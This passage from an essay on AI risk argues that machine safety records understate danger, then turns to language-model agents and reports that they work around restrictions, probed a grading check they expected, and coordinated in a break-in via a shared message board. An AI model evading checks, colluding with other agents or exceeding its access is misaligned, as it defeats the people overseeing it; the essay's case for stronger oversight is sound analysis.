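The larger N is hard to defend because thousands of jets share a few designs, so they are not independent, and no single jet could ruin a society whatever its autopilot did. Its safe flights are therefore very little evidence about a machine that could. Counting a billion toasters would also bring the bound close to zero, while adding just as little evidence about dangerous machines. Even a bound of 0.01% per machine would allow for up to 100 catastrophes if it applied to a million agents.

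The calculation also assumes that the new machine belongs with the old ones, and doubt about that can outweigh everything else. Suppose someone is 80% sure that agents belong in the class with the 0.01% bound, and would put the risk at 10% if they do not. The combined figure is:

0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2%

Almost all of that 2% comes from the possibility that agents belong elsewhere. A longer clean record for airliners would hardly change it.

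Near misses make a clean record less reassuring. If each of five near misses had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, there was still a 59% chance that none would (0.9⁵). Stanislav Petrov's decision to distrust the Soviet warning system could be taken as proof that human judgement works or as luck, and we can't tell which from the fact that no nuclear war followed.

Reporting bias makes containment look rarer than it is when contained failures go unreported, as they often do. It makes containment look more common when nobody notices a failure, as when people pay a false debt without complaint. Aviation reduces the problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it records what journalists found and chose to cover.

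Survivorship bias is a further problem. Owners withdraw or redesign machines that fail badly, so those still in service after decades are safer than the first ones built. Judging a new kind of machine by their record is therefore too favourable unless the record includes the early versions. And no record could include an accident that killed everyone, so we can infer little from the absence of one about how likely it was.

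### The same features in language-model agents

Operators can use the systems around an agent to restrict what it can do, but commercial pressure favours giving agents a wider range of actions. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the growing popularity of agents with access to a user's computer, files and online services, including OpenClaw, which spread rapidly after its release in November 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a wallet that lets its agents make purchases, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. A bank could enforce a spending limit on such a wallet whatever the agent did. The limit would have to cover total spending, because capping only the size of each purchase would repeat Boeing's mistake of limiting each MCAS activation but not the number of activations.

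A developer can still override a model from outside if the model runs on the developer's computers, as Anthropic showed when it suspended two of its models for all users. The developer loses that control when people can download the model. Even with an outside override, someone has to notice the failure in time, so agents that act quickly also need automatic cut-offs like the exchange's pause.

The old assumption that a machine won't adapt to being stopped is the one weakening most clearly. Agents already work around restrictions, and there is some evidence that they also respond to checks they expect. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were doing reconnaissance on a grading check that OpenAI never ran, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). No relay or order router acted on the prospect of an inspection. Training can reduce such behaviour,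 but nobody can yet rely on that training in unfamiliar situations.

AI agents are also less isolated from one another than aircraft are. About 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face operation, and METR reconstructed a message board they had used. Developers can keep agents apart by denying them shared storage and passwords, but copies of one model will still tend to have the same weaknesses.

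Investigators of AI incidents have much less power than those who investigate air crashes. METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, without payment. They were there by agreement, with seven questions settled beforehand. OpenAI could redact their report, although they said OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. An air accident bureau can investigate without the manufacturer's consent, and an aviation regulator can ground a fleet over the manufacturer's objections. Governments do have some power over AI companies. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, as Rike and Buchanan report. Legislators could go further, without any technical breakthrough, by giving a regulator standing authority to inspect and suspend AI systems.
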